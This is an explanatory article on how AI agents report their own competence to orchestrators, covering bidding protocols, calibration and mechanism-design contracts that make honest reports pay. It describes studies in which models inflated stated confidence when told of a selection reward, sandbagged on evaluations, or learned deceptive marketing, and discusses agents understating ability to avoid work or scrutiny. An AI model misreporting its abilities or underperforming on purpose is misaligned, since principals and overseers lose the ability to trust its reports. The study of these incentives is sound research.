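# Capability misreporting by AI agents in task allocation and delegation

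## How agents come to report their own competence

An AI agent is a language model together with the tools, software and context it uses to carry out tasks. When several agents could do the same job, an orchestrator (a program, another model or a person) has to choose among them, often with little information beyond what each agent states about itself beforehand. Such a statement, called a capability report, may give a chance of success, a cost or a list of skills. Capability misreporting means giving a report that overstates or understates the agent's ability, whether deliberately or not.

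Suppose an orchestrator must choose one of three agents to fix a software bug, and the agent is paid only if it succeeds. A working fix is worth $100 to the principal, the party who wants the work and bears the loss if it fails. Agent A reports a 90% chance of success and asks $40, agent B reports 70% and asks $30, and agent C reports 50% and asks $20. Multiplying each chance by what the principal would keep after paying the agent gives $54 for A, $49 for B and $40 for C, so A gets the job. If A's real chance is 60%, the principal can expect only $36 from it, less than from either rival. Underreporting also does damage. If B's real chance is 85%, its offer is worth $59.50, the most of the three, but A still gets the job because B reported 70%.

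Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) built a working version of this arrangement in *MarketBench*. Six language models bid on bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. Each bid included a price, a chance of success and an expected completion time. The operator's formula multiplied the chance of success by the value left after the price, then subtracted both the expected running cost and a penalty multiplied by the chance of failure. SWE-bench suits this kind of study because its tests give a pass or fail result to compare with the stated chance.

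An orchestrator may need agents to report their own competence even though there are few leading models and anyone can measure them. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that performance varies from task to task in ways that nobody fully predicts, and that an agent consists of more than its model. Their own runs support the second point. GPT-5.2 fixed 37 of 50 bugs inside a scaffold (the software around a model) that let it run commands, see test results and revise. The same model fixed 24 of the same 50 in a barer scaffold, which accepted a single patch per attempt and allowed two attempts. An outside orchestrator may therefore be unable to judge how good an agent is from its model alone.

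### The forms a report takes

The oldest form of competence report is the bid. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how processors in a network can share out work by something like contracting. A node with a task acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement describing the task, the conditions for bidders, the information a bid must contain and the deadline. Idle nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements and bid on the most attractive. Each bid carries a "brief specification of the capabilities of the node", and the manager ranks the bids and sends an award. In Smith's example, a simulated network for tracking vehicles, a manager without sensors asks for nodes in its area that have some. A node replies with its position and the names of three sensors, and the award specifies which two to use.

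Smith's manager accepts these descriptions without checking them. This was reasonable because the nodes were cooperating parts of one problem solver, and a node could look up whether it had a sensor. Both conditions are less likely to hold when the bidders are language models from different companies. A self-interested bidder may gain by bidding on everything and carrying out only the most profitable jobs. Even a cooperative bidder has to estimate its chances of success, because a model has no internal list of the bugs it can fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the Contract Net to language models, treats the bid as self-assessment and cautions that models often overestimate their abilities. It recommends adding each agent's past success rate on similar tasks to the bid.

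A confidence score is a barer kind of report, a single number that an agent returns when the orchestrator asks. Agora, a system by Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, splits a question into smaller units of work and queries every eligible agent once per unit. The agents name no price. The system adjusts each stated confidence in the light of past accuracy, works out the agent's cost from its token prices and speed, and computes

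bid = p^γ − β × cost

where p is the adjusted confidence, γ is an exponent of at most 1 that makes small differences between high confidences matter less, and β sets how heavily cost counts. The highest bid wins the unit. The word "bid" is a little misleading here, since the orchestrator does the bidding on the agents' behalf and the confidence is the only part that comes from them.

A published skill description exists before any task is discussed. The best-known format is the Agent Card of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could exchange work. The card is a file at a fixed web address. According to *agent discovery*, a page of the A2A Project's documentation, client agents read the card to decide whether a remote agent suits a task. They have little other information about it, because the protocol assumes that the remote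 agent is opaque, with its model, tools, memory and plan hidden (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at". Each skill has fields for a name, a description, keywords, example requests and technical details such as file formats, but none for a measured success rate. If two agents' cards both list "fixes Python bugs", an orchestrator cannot tell from the cards that one agent succeeds 90% of the time and the other 40%.

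### Why a report can be wrong

If an agent's stated success rate is 90% but it succeeds 60% of the time, it may be exaggerating to get selected, it may be mistaken, or it may not have produced the figure itself.

An agent misreports strategically when it believes one thing about its chances of success and reports another to gain a reward. To detect this, an experimenter needs some record of what the agent believes. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded models' confidence, then told them the reward for being selected and asked again. The reported confidence went up. The natural remedy is to change how reports are rewarded. The bug-fixing market in *MarketBench* partly does this by penalizing a failed fix more heavily when the agent had stated a higher chance of success.

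Agents can misjudge their own competence even when they have no incentive to misreport it. In a separate part of their study, Fradkin and Krishnan asked each model to estimate its chance of fixing each of 93 bugs in one attempt, with no job to win. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's estimates averaged 92.9% and GPT-5.2's averaged 63.2%, but both models went on to fix 80.6% of the bugs. An orchestrator relying on these estimates would have seen a gap of about 30 points between agents with the same success rate. The test setup may partly explain GPT-5.2's low estimates. The prompt supplied the bug report and the test commands, while the pass rates came from runs in the richer scaffold, so a model that expected to work without that scaffold's tools would have guessed low.

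Heavier penalties do not correct an agent that sincerely believes its stated confidence, but information about its past results might. When Fradkin and Krishnan began the prompt with a short summary of each model's past pass rate and overconfidence, the average stated chance of success across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, against an actual pass rate of 79.0%. The orchestrator can also make the correction. Agora learns from earlier results how far to trust a stated confidence on a given type of task. *Position* (2026), which argues for orchestrators that use Bayesian reasoning, treats a model's stated confidence as a noisy observation to calibrate against outcomes. Correction by the orchestrator works as long as the agent's reporting habits stay the same, but a strategic agent that learns its 90% is being discounted to 70% can start stating 99%.

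The developer usually writes an agent's published description. Ghumare advises builders that the card's example requests are "closer to product copy than to documentation", because a routing agent reads the skills list when it decides where to send work. Inaccurate descriptions are at least as likely to come from carelessness as from salesmanship. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for cards to list in a public directory and found that most of them did not follow the standard. That finding concerns the cards' format, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the listed skills are accurate, but a publisher who gets the format wrong may not have tested the skills either. A card can also become outdated if the developer moves the agent to a cheaper model and doesn't update the description. Rewarding the model or improving its self-knowledge will not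 change a file that somebody else wrote, so the developer has to test the agent and correct the file, or answer for the consequences.

These cases look much alike to the orchestrator. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, makes the general point that when one agent delegates to another, the opacity of the process obscures the difference between incompetence and malice. A single inflated number does not reveal its cause, so it is more informative to vary what the agent stands to gain and check whether the number changes.

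### Where an unpaid agent gets an incentive

A language model has no financial needs, although the language of bids and prices suggests a contractor who does. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions. But they also cite experiments in which leading models tailored their behaviour to evaluations, sometimes by deliberately performing below their ability, which is called sandbagging. In any case, an agent can act as if it wanted to be chosen without wanting anything in the ordinary sense.

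Training can lead agents to overstate their competence. Rewarding a model whenever an evaluator picks its output, or whenever the output looks successful, reinforces whatever behaviour led to that result, including exaggeration. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. In the sales setting, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and deceptive behaviour appeared even when the models were instructed to remain truthful. These models were promoting products and candidates, so applying the result to claims about their own skill is an inference, though a modest one. An agent trained this way might overstate its competence out of something like habit, without any calculation about the task at hand. Such overstatement would be neither clearly strategic nor simply a mistake, and a new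 payment rule in the prompt might not undo it.

A prompt can also supply the goal directly, such as by telling an agent to win as many contracts as it can. How much this matters seems to depend on how plainly the prompt states the payoff. In an experiment from *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of reports about the factors behind an answer, some truthful and others that omitted or exaggerated factors. When the menu showed each option's expected payoff, the models almost always chose the option with the highest one, suppressing factors under one audit rule and telling the truth under another. When the prompt described only the audit rule and left the models to work out the best choice, they chose the truthful report much less often. So a rule that rewards honesty may have little effect on a model that has not worked out the reward,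 and a model may miss a chance to gain from a false report until somebody points it out.

The company that runs an agent can also influence how the agent's competence is reported. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, describes platforms that route users' queries to competing model providers, most of which charge a fixed price per token, the unit of text that models process. These providers earn more when they receive more work, and the price does not depend on the quality of the answer. An agent's operator typically chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and publishes its skill description, so the operator's commercial interest in selection can affect the report in several ways even if the model itself has no stake in being selected. Tomašev and colleagues expect the situation to change entirely once agents act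 for many different people and organisations that do not know one another's objectives. A firm that runs both the orchestrator and all the agents is closer to Smith's cooperating network, where honest error is probably the larger concern.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated when its stated chances of success match its success rate, and miscalibrated when they don't, whatever the cause. Discrimination is the degree to which an agent's reports separate the tasks it can do from those it cannot. An agent can be calibrated without discriminating. For example, an agent that states a 70% chance on each of ten tasks and succeeds at seven is calibrated, but its reports are useless for choosing among those tasks because it gave the same estimate for the ones it failed as for the ones it completed.

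The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A stated 70% scores 0.09 when the agent succeeds and 0.49 when it fails, so the agent above averages 0.21. The table compares that agent with two invented agents that also succeed at seven tasks in ten.

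| Stated chances | Successes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten tasks | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 100% on five tasks, 40% on the other five | 5 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0.12 |
| 60% on seven tasks, 50% on the other three | 7 of 7, then 0 of 3 | 0.19 |

The agent in the middle row is calibrated and discriminates, so an orchestrator can safely give it the first five tasks and find other agents for the rest. The agent in the bottom row discriminates perfectly but is badly miscalibrated, since it always succeeds when it reports 60% and always fails when it reports 50%. An orchestrator with enough past results could learn to correct its numbers and would then have the best forecaster of the three. Correction would not help with the agent that reports 70% for every task, because the corrected number would still be the same for every task.

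Researchers often report Brier skill, which is one minus the ratio of an agent's Brier score to the score from always stating the average success rate. The flat 70% has a skill of zero and the middle agent about 0.43, while a negative value means that the orchestrator would have done better using the average instead of the agent's reports. The flat report still helps a little when the rival agent succeeds only half the time, but an orchestrator that has tallied past results already has that information. Fradkin and Krishnan's case for bidding depends on self-assessments adding information about the particular task, since one that restates what the principal already knows adds little.

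## Theory: contracts that make an honest report pay

An agent that knows its chances on a particular task still needs a reason to report them truthfully. Mechanism design, the branch of game theory concerned with rules for self-interested participants, studies how the principal's payments can provide that reason. A payment rule is incentive compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) looked for such rules for agents that privately know both their cost of doing a task and their probability of failing at it.

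Paying a fixed fee for success doesn't make agents report honestly if the principal picks whichever agent reports the highest chance of success. Suppose the fee is 100, an agent that fails gets nothing, and attempting the task costs the agents nothing. An agent with a 30% chance of success expects to earn 30 if it wins the job and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting a higher figure can only improve its odds of winning the job, so it reports 100%. Every other agent has the same reason to do so, and the principal receives identical reports.

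The cost of attempting a job deters only agents with very little chance of success. If success pays 200 and an attempt costs the agent 10, the agent profits on average whenever its chance of success is above 5%, so an agent with a 6% chance will still claim to be certain.

### Why the usual auction payment fails

If every agent were sure to succeed and differed only in cost, a Vickrey auction would solve the problem. The agent that reports the lowest cost wins, and the principal pays it the second-lowest reported cost. An agent's report affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid if it does, so it can't gain by misreporting. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment extends this idea to more complicated choices by paying each agent the amount its presence adds to everyone else's welfare, calculated from the reports.

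*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) shows how an agent that might fail can profit by overstating its chance of success. In its example, a task is worth 300 to the principal, and three agents have costs of 100, 150 and 200 and success rates of 50%, 90% and 100%. The second agent has the highest expected net value, at 0.9 × 300 − 150 = 120, compared with 100 for the third and 50 for the first. But if the first agent claims it is certain to succeed, its expected net value appears to be 200. It wins the task, and the VCG formula pays it 300 − 120 = 180 whether or not it succeeds. The agent makes 80 after its cost, and the principal has paid 180 for work worth 150 on average.

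The formula fails here because the principal's benefit depends partly on the winner's true ability, but the payment is computed from the ability the winner reported. In an ordinary auction, agents have private information only about their own costs, and the principal's benefit depends only on who does the job. When ability is also private, the payment has to depend on the outcome, which reflects the agent's true ability regardless of what it reported.

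### Paying on the outcome

Porter and colleagues keep the VCG idea but put the actual result where the winner's stated chance used to be. In their SingleTask mechanism, each agent reports a cost c and a chance p. The principal, to whom success is worth V, gives the task to the agent with the highest p·V − c. Let h be the highest p·V − c among the other agents, or zero if none of them is worth hiring. The winner then receives

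V − h if it succeeds, and −h if it fails.

A winner that fails therefore owes the principal h. The other agents neither receive nor pay anything. In the paper's example, V is 210 and there are three agents.

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | p·V − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

If all three are honest, agent 3 wins. The best alternative is agent 2's 110, so agent 3 receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. Its expected payment is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 = 79, which leaves 19 after its cost of 60.

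Suppose agent 1 claims it is certain to succeed. Its apparent value rises to 180 and it wins the task, but the best alternative is now agent 3's 129, so agent 1 receives 81 on success and pays 129 on failure. Its real chance of success is 50%, so it expects to lose 24 on the contract and another 30 in costs, a total of 54. Understating doesn't help either. If agent 3 claims 70%, its apparent value drops to 87, agent 2 gets the task, and agent 3 misses out on the 19 it could expect to earn by reporting honestly.

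The same reasoning covers every possible lie. A winner's expected profit is p·V − c − h, where p and c are its true chance of success and true cost, and h depends only on the other agents' reports. This profit is positive exactly when the agent is the best choice for the principal. Honest reporting therefore ensures that an agent wins exactly when winning is profitable, whatever the others report.

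The principal bears no risk. If agent 3 succeeds, the principal gains 210 and pays out 100. If agent 3 fails, the principal collects 110 from agent 3. Either way, the principal nets 110, as if agent 3 had bought the task for 110 and kept the proceeds.

SingleTask makes honest reporting safe, but it doesn't reward precision. Agent 3 gets the same contract whether it reports 90%, 100% or anything else above about 81%, because all of these beat agent 2. Zhou and colleagues credit Boutilier (2011) with showing that an orchestrator that also wants an accurate number can combine a proper scoring rule with suitable compensation. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to an honest probability.

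### Tasks that interact

When several tasks have separate values, the principal can run SingleTask on each. Honesty is then an agent's best policy whatever the others report, no honest agent expects to lose money, the principal doesn't expect to lose money, and the tasks go to whoever creates the most value. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can have all four properties once the tasks are worth more together than apart.

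Their proof uses a case with two tasks, worth 3 to the principal if both get done and nothing otherwise, and two agents, each able to do only one of them. Each agent's cost is either 0 or 2. If agent 1's cost is 2 and agent 2's is 0, the pair is still worth hiring, so the principal must pay agent 1 at least 2. If agent 1's cost is really 0, it could claim a cost of 2, so it must also get at least 2 for reporting honestly. The same goes for agent 2, so when both costs are 0, the principal pays at least 4 for work worth 3. Their own mechanism pays each agent the full 3 in this situation, because the project is worthless if either is missing. Porter and colleagues point out that similar overpayment occurs when nobody can fail, so this difficulty has little to do with unreliability.

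Unreliability is a bigger problem when one task can't start until another has succeeded. Porter and colleagues describe a parcel that is worth 20 to the principal if it arrives. It can travel over a single link that works 10% of the time, or over two links in a row that each work 50% of the time, and every attempt costs 1. Agent 1 owns the single link and the first of the pair, and agent 2 owns the second of the pair. If both agents report honestly, the two-link route is better, and agent 2 expects to gain 2.5 from its contract. That contract charges agent 2 a fine of 2 whenever the parcel fails to arrive, even if agent 1 lost it on the first link. If the first link never works but agent 1 has claimed that it works 50% of the time, agent 2 loses 2 every time, and would do better to say that its own link is useless and stay out.

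Agent 2's best report thus depends on whether agent 1 told the truth. Dependence between tasks is provably enough by itself to rule out the four properties together. If the tasks are also worth more in combination, no mechanism can make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others report while choosing the best allocation and sparing honest agents an expected loss, even if the principal is willing to lose money. A weaker guarantee is still possible, under which honesty is an agent's best policy as long as all the others are honest too. Splitting one job among several AI agents tends to create this kind of dependence, since a coding agent can't fix a bug that another agent was supposed to find and didn't.

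The principal's finances recover if it can verify each agent's costs afterwards. In Porter and colleagues' scheme for this case, the principal reimburses actual costs and gives every agent, including those without a task, a small share of the value created net of all costs. With a 5% share in the three-agent example, each agent would receive 7.50 if agent 3 succeeded and pay 3 if it failed. Agent 1 then has no incentive to take the job from agent 3, because its own expected bonus would fall from 6.45 to 3.75. The principal can make the shares as small as it likes and keep nearly all the value. The scheme also works for interacting tasks, though it still relies on the other agents' honesty.

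Small shares also weaken the incentive to report honestly. By claiming certainty, Agent 1 loses 54 under SingleTask, 2.70 with a 5% share and 0.54 with a 1% share. A perfectly rational agent would respond to any of these losses, but a language model may not respond to the smallest, since models in the audit-rule experiment often overlooked an incentive unless somebody spelled out the payoffs. On the other hand, costs are easier to verify for software than for most contractors, because an orchestrator that runs the agents on its own machines can meter their tokens and computing time.

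### Reliability as others see it

Ramchurn and colleagues object that an honest self-report can still mislead. In their running example, a film company keeps hiring a contractor called PoorRender. The contractor sincerely rates itself as reliable because it thinks its images are good enough for a feature film, but the company disagrees. A customer who has given an agent ten tasks can also learn from one who has given it fifty.

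In the trust-based mechanisms, each agent reports its cost and its estimate of every agent's chance of success, including its own. The principal combines the estimates about each agent into a single figure called trust, typically by taking a weighted average. It then assigns the task as SingleTask does, but uses trust instead of the self-reported chance of success.

Asking agents about their rivals creates a new way to cheat. For example, two agents with no costs compete for a task worth 1, and their estimates count equally. Agent 1 puts its own chance of success at 60% and agent 2's at 100%. Agent 2 puts agent 1's chance at 80% and its own at 60%. The averages are 70% for agent 1 and 80% for agent 2, so agent 2 should win. The principal uses Porter and colleagues' payment but, to be safe, ignores everything an agent said when calculating what that agent must give up. If agent 1 now reports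 that agent 2 has no chance, agent 2's average falls to 30% and agent 1 wins. Agent 1 must give up only 0.6, the value of assigning the task to agent 2 based on agent 2's opinion alone. It therefore expects 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, compared with nothing if it had been honest.

The remedy gives the losers a stake in the result as well. The winner receives the value of the task if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and each loser receives the same amount less the winner's reported cost. The principal then subtracts from every agent's payment a sum that doesn't depend on that agent's own reports. Each agent's expected profit rises and falls with the value of the whole arrangement, so an agent that disparages a better rival lowers its own expected profit.

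Getting honest reports this way is expensive. In one example from Ramchurn and colleagues, every estimate lies between 60% and 80%, the task is worth 1, and the principal subtracts 0.6 from each agent's payment. Both agents receive 0.4 if the winner succeeds and pay 0.6 if it fails, so the loser can owe money for a failure it had no part in. If some agents might have only a 30% chance of success and the principal wants them to take part, it can subtract no more than 0.3. Its expected payments can then reach 1.0 for work that succeeds 80% of the time. Ramchurn and colleagues accept that a principal may prefer to let agents with such low chances stay out. The best allocation can also be slow to compute. Their program took up to a minute to find it with 50 agents and 6 tasks, and hours with 70 agents and 8 tasks.

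Researchers disagree about which formulas the principal can use to combine the agents' estimates. Ramchurn and colleagues hold that their payments work with any formula. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, conclude that honest reporting is guaranteed only if the formula is multilinear, meaning that the combined estimate changes linearly with each agent's estimate when the others are held fixed. A weighted average meets this condition, but a median, which would be a natural defence against a few malicious ratings, does not. Zhao and colleagues omit the proof of their result, so the question isn't settled, but a weighted average is safe on either view.

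An orchestrator with its own good records of agents' past results can avoid most of these problems, because it doesn't have to pay anyone for an honest opinion. Agora, for example, uses past results to adjust each agent's stated confidence. Trust-based payments are more useful when other firms have the relevant experience.

### What the contracts assume

SingleTask requires each agent to know its own chance of success, and it treats a sincere mistake like a lie. If agent 1 in the three-agent example truly believed that it couldn't fail, it would win the task, expect a profit of 51 and lose 54 on average. The principal would keep 129 whatever happened. Sincere underconfidence, however, hurts the principal. If agent 3 believed that its chance was 70%, agent 2 would win, the best alternative would appear to be worth 87, and the principal would keep 87 instead of 110. A human contractor who kept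 losing money would revise their opinion of themselves or go out of business, but a language model won't learn from its losses unless somebody includes them in its prompt or its training.

Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human, to forgive divine)*, criticise harsh penalties in theoretical work because designers assume that rational agents will never incur them, but agents that are unsure of their own private information will sometimes be wrong. In their own example, which involves no money, several owners want to run jobs on one machine before a deadline. Each owner states how long its job will take, and the scheduler runs the shortest first and cuts off any job that exceeds its stated time. Owners that know how long their jobs will take do best to report it truthfully.

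When owners are unsure how long their jobs will take, those with short jobs add a safety margin, while those with long jobs, which otherwise wouldn't run, gamble on reporting a short length. The scheduler may then start with the long jobs, cut each of them off and finish none. Feige and Tennenholtz prove that no scheduling rule can guarantee to finish any fixed fraction of the jobs that the best schedule would, even when each job has only two possible lengths, the longer at most twice the shorter. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to paid contracts, where an agent already expresses its doubt by stating a probability. But it shows that a rule that works perfectly for agents with exact self-knowledge can fail badly for agents with slightly less.

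The contracts also rely on agents being risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. Agent 3's expected profit of 19 comes from a 90% chance of gaining 40 and a 10% chance of losing 170, and a cautious agent might avoid that gamble by understating its ability. Zhao and colleagues prove that payment based on checked results secures honesty in general if and only if agents are neutral towards the risk of failure. It is not obvious how to tell what attitude to risk a language model has, or whether that attitude stays the same when the prompt changes. The company behind the agent may be closer to risk-neutral. Over a thousand independent jobs like agent 3's, it would expect to make 19,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. The risk is much greater if one weakness in the model makes it fail on many similar jobs at once.

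The fines matter even more. If the principal couldn't collect any fine from agent 1, the false claim of certainty would earn that agent an average profit of 10.50 instead of a loss of 54. The lie is profitable whenever agent 1 would pay less than 21 of the 129 it owes. Buyers know this problem well from bidders who cannot pay. Porter and colleagues admit that fines may be undesirable and write, "Currently, we do not know how to deal with this issue". In the 2002 conference version, later posted online as Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, they note that agents without costs would claim certainty under any rule that never gives them a negative payment. That remark applies to rules that pay losers nothing, but a principal can do without fines in the zero-cost case if it gives every agent a share of the winner's success.

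Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, work out how well a principal can do without fines. The principal pays only the agent it selects, only on success, and can't observe whether that agent makes an effort. Unlike Porter and colleagues, they assume that the principal knows how likely each combination of cost and ability is. They find that an agent's incentives in this setting depend on a single number, its cost divided by its chance of success, which is the smallest success payment that makes an attempt worthwhile.

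Suppose a principal doesn't know whether an agent resembles agent 1, with a cost of 30 and a 50% chance of success, or agent 3, with a cost of 60 and a 90% chance. Their ratios of cost to success probability are 60 and about 67, so any success payment that attracts the reliable type also attracts the unreliable one. Without fines, an incentive-compatible rule must therefore give the job to the unreliable type at least as often, although that type creates a value of 75 and the reliable type creates 129. With fines, SingleTask can give the job to the reliable type more often.

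Bollini and colleagues find the most profitable rule under these conditions, and it is quick to compute. The rule is guaranteed to earn at least 1/(N × K) of the profit of a principal that could see every agent's cost and ability, where N is the number of agents and K is the number of types each might be. For five agents with four possible types each, that is a twentieth. The worst cases are about this bad, but the rule may do much better in an ordinary market.

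One option between unlimited fines and none is to ask agents what fine they would accept. *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization* (Ma, Meir and colleagues, 2016) proposes this for people who book rooms or laboratory equipment and then don't turn up. Each person bids the largest no-show penalty they would accept, the highest bidder gets the booking, and the penalty is the second-highest bid. Someone who gains 10 from using the room would accept a penalty of up to 90 if they are 90% sure to come, but only 10 if they are 50% sure. The bid reveals reliability without anyone stating a probability, but it also reflects how much the person wants the room, so a keen but unreliable bidder can look reliable. If the penalty is capped, bidders who would accept the maximum compete by offering a fee that they pay whether or not they turn up. An orchestrator could similarly ask agents what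 penalty for failure they would accept at a given price, provided that someone will pay it on the agent's behalf.

All of these payments depend on a verdict about whether the task succeeded, and Ramchurn and colleagues state that their model assumes everyone agrees on it. Software tests come close to giving such a verdict for bug fixes, but judgments of PoorRender's images don't. If the check sometimes passes bad work, the contract gives agents a reason to report their chance of passing the check, which is higher than their chance of doing the job. In the three-agent example, with the other reports unchanged, claiming certainty becomes profitable for agent 1 once the check passes a little over half of that agent's failed attempts.

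### Agents that fail on purpose

Porter and colleagues formally model agents that try their best and sometimes fail. They also consider agents that accept a task and then skip it to save the cost, and they believe that many of their results still hold. They argue that the payment ties each agent's profit to the total value created, so if skipping a task increased that total, the mechanism wouldn't have assigned the task to anyone. Agent 3, for example, expects to gain 19 by trying and would lose 110 by not trying.

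The 2002 version made this claim for all its results. The 2008 version makes an exception for tasks that depend on each other, where an agent can fail an early task on purpose to avoid the cost of the later ones. It leaves open how to extend the guarantee to that case. It also leaves aside agents that fail out of malice or irrationality, and describes even finding a reasonable model of such agents as a major challenge.

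The argument covers only what an agent gains or loses under the contract, but an agent may have other reasons to avoid a task, such as escaping work or scrutiny. Agent 3 gains 19 from reporting honestly, so if avoiding the task is worth more than that, it does better to understate its ability and let agent 2 have the job.

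## Procurement: what buyers learned about bidders' claims

Porter and colleagues' contracts work only if the winner can pay its fines and both sides accept the verdict on its work. Governments and firms that buy roads, weapons or custom software often can't count on either condition. Procurement economists have studied for decades how a buyer should treat a bidder that promises good work at a low price.

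### Quality that a contract can specify

Some promises are easy to enforce. If a builder offers to finish a road ten days early, the buyer can write the date into the contract and check whether the builder meets it. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) models this kind of government procurement as a scoring auction, in which firms bid both a price and a quality, and the buyer ranks the bids by a formula announced in advance.

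Suppose each day saved is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and a bid's score is $20,000 times the days saved, minus the price. Two firms have the same basic building costs, which are left out here. Saving d days costs firm A an extra $1,000 × d² and firm B twice as much. Each firm gets its best score by saving days until another day would cost more than the $20,000 it adds. For A that means ten days at a cost of $100,000, and for B five days at a cost of $50,000. Without losing money, A can offer a score of up to $100,000 and B up to $50,000. In a second-score auction, the winner only has to match the runner-up's score, so A charges $150,000 to save ten days. A makes a profit of $50,000, and the buyer also gains $50,000.

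Che finds that the buyer does better to commit to a formula that gives quality less weight than it is worth to the buyer. If the formula credits only $16,000 a day, A offers eight days and B four. B's best score is now $32,000, and A matches it by charging $96,000 for eight days worth $160,000 to the buyer. The buyer's gain rises to $64,000. The road opens two days later than is ideal, but the lower weight narrows A's advantage over B and so reduces A's profit.

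*MarketBench* ranks bids with a formula that resembles a procurement scoring rule, with a probability in place of the number of days. A buyer can't enforce a probability the way it enforces a date, because it can't tell from a single job whether the probability was wrong. A builder that promised to save ten days and saved only six has broken its contract, but an agent that stated a 90% chance of success and then failed may have been telling the truth.

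### Quality that nobody can verify

Buyers often discover the quality of what they bought long after paying. Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, analyse purchases where sellers know the quality of what they sell and the buyer doesn't. In their model, a better product costs more to supply, and the contract can't make payment depend on quality. Zhang (2025) restates the model in *Optimal Procurement Design*.

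In a hypothetical example, two builders are each equally likely to be careful or shoddy. A careful builder spends 60 on work worth 120 to the buyer, while a shoddy builder spends 20 on work worth 30. The buyer holds a Vickrey auction, which pays the winner the second-lowest bid.

| Bidders | Probability | Winner | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shoddy | 25% | Shoddy | 20 | 10 |
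| One of each | 50% | Shoddy | 60 | −30 |
| Both careful | 25% | Careful | 60 | 60 |

The buyer gains 2.5 on average, but would gain 15 by skipping the auction and offering 60 to the first builder on its list, because either type would accept and half of the builders are careful. Adding a third builder to the auction reduces the average gain to 1.25, because it is less likely that all the bidders are careful.

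Manelli and Vincent find that auctions are frequently inefficient when only suppliers know the quality of what they offer. Often the buyer's best procedure is to rank the potential suppliers and make each in turn a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts. In the working-paper version (Manelli and Vincent 1992), they make the stronger claim that auctions are the best choice in only a small class of environments.

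In this model, the best any procedure can do for careful builders is give them the same chance of a contract as shoddy ones. Careful builders need a price that covers their cost of 60, and any contract at that price is even more attractive to shoddy builders, whose cost is 20. If claiming to be careful improved the odds of getting such a contract, shoddy builders would make the same claim. Bollini and colleagues' result for agents that can't be fined has a similar cause.

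There are less drastic remedies than giving up price competition altogether. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) proposes a "lowball lottery auction", which is a Vickrey auction with a minimum bid. Low-cost suppliers can still take part, but if several bid the minimum, the buyer picks one of them at random and pays it that price.

In their example, two suppliers have costs between 0 and 1, and work that costs c to supply is worth 4c − 2c² to the buyer. An ordinary Vickrey auction gives the buyer an average gain of about 0.33, as does a pure lottery at a price of 1. An auction with a floor of 0.75 gives about 0.37. The floor helps because quality improves fastest with cost among the cheapest suppliers, so price competition does the most damage there. Above the floor, the buyer still benefits from competition.

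Zhang extends this to cases where the damage occurs somewhere in the middle of the price range. The buyer bars bids in that range, and sellers who would have bid there round up to the next permitted bid, where a lottery breaks the tie. Both designs assume the buyer knows how quality tends to vary with cost, even though it can't tell how good any particular bidder is. An orchestrator would need to know something similar about agents, such as how much less reliable the cheap ones are on a given kind of task.

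### Bidders with little to lose

A low bid can also come from a firm that won't have to pay for its mistakes. Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk's *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (2003) models builders with identical costs but different amounts of money behind them. The paper's formula for the lowest price a firm will accept can be applied to a project with an 80% chance of costing 90 and a 20% chance of costing 140, for an average of 100.

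A firm with assets of at least 40 can absorb the loss if the project costs 140, so it bids the average cost of 100. A firm with no assets bids 90, because it breaks even if the project costs 90 and goes bankrupt if the project costs 140, leaving the buyer to pay the excess. A firm with assets of 20 bids 95. In a Vickrey auction among these three, the firm with no assets wins and receives 95. The buyer pays 95 if the project costs 90 and 140 if the firm goes bankrupt, which averages 104. Bankruptcy also brings delays, legal fees and a new tender. If those cost 30, the average rises to 110, although a solvent firm would have done the job for 100.

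More bidders make this result more likely. If each firm has a 20% chance of being too poor to absorb the bad outcome, such a firm will win 49% of auctions with three bidders and 89% of auctions with ten. Calveras and colleagues caution that this follows from their assumption that all firms have equal costs. In a real market, an extra bidder might be a more efficient builder.

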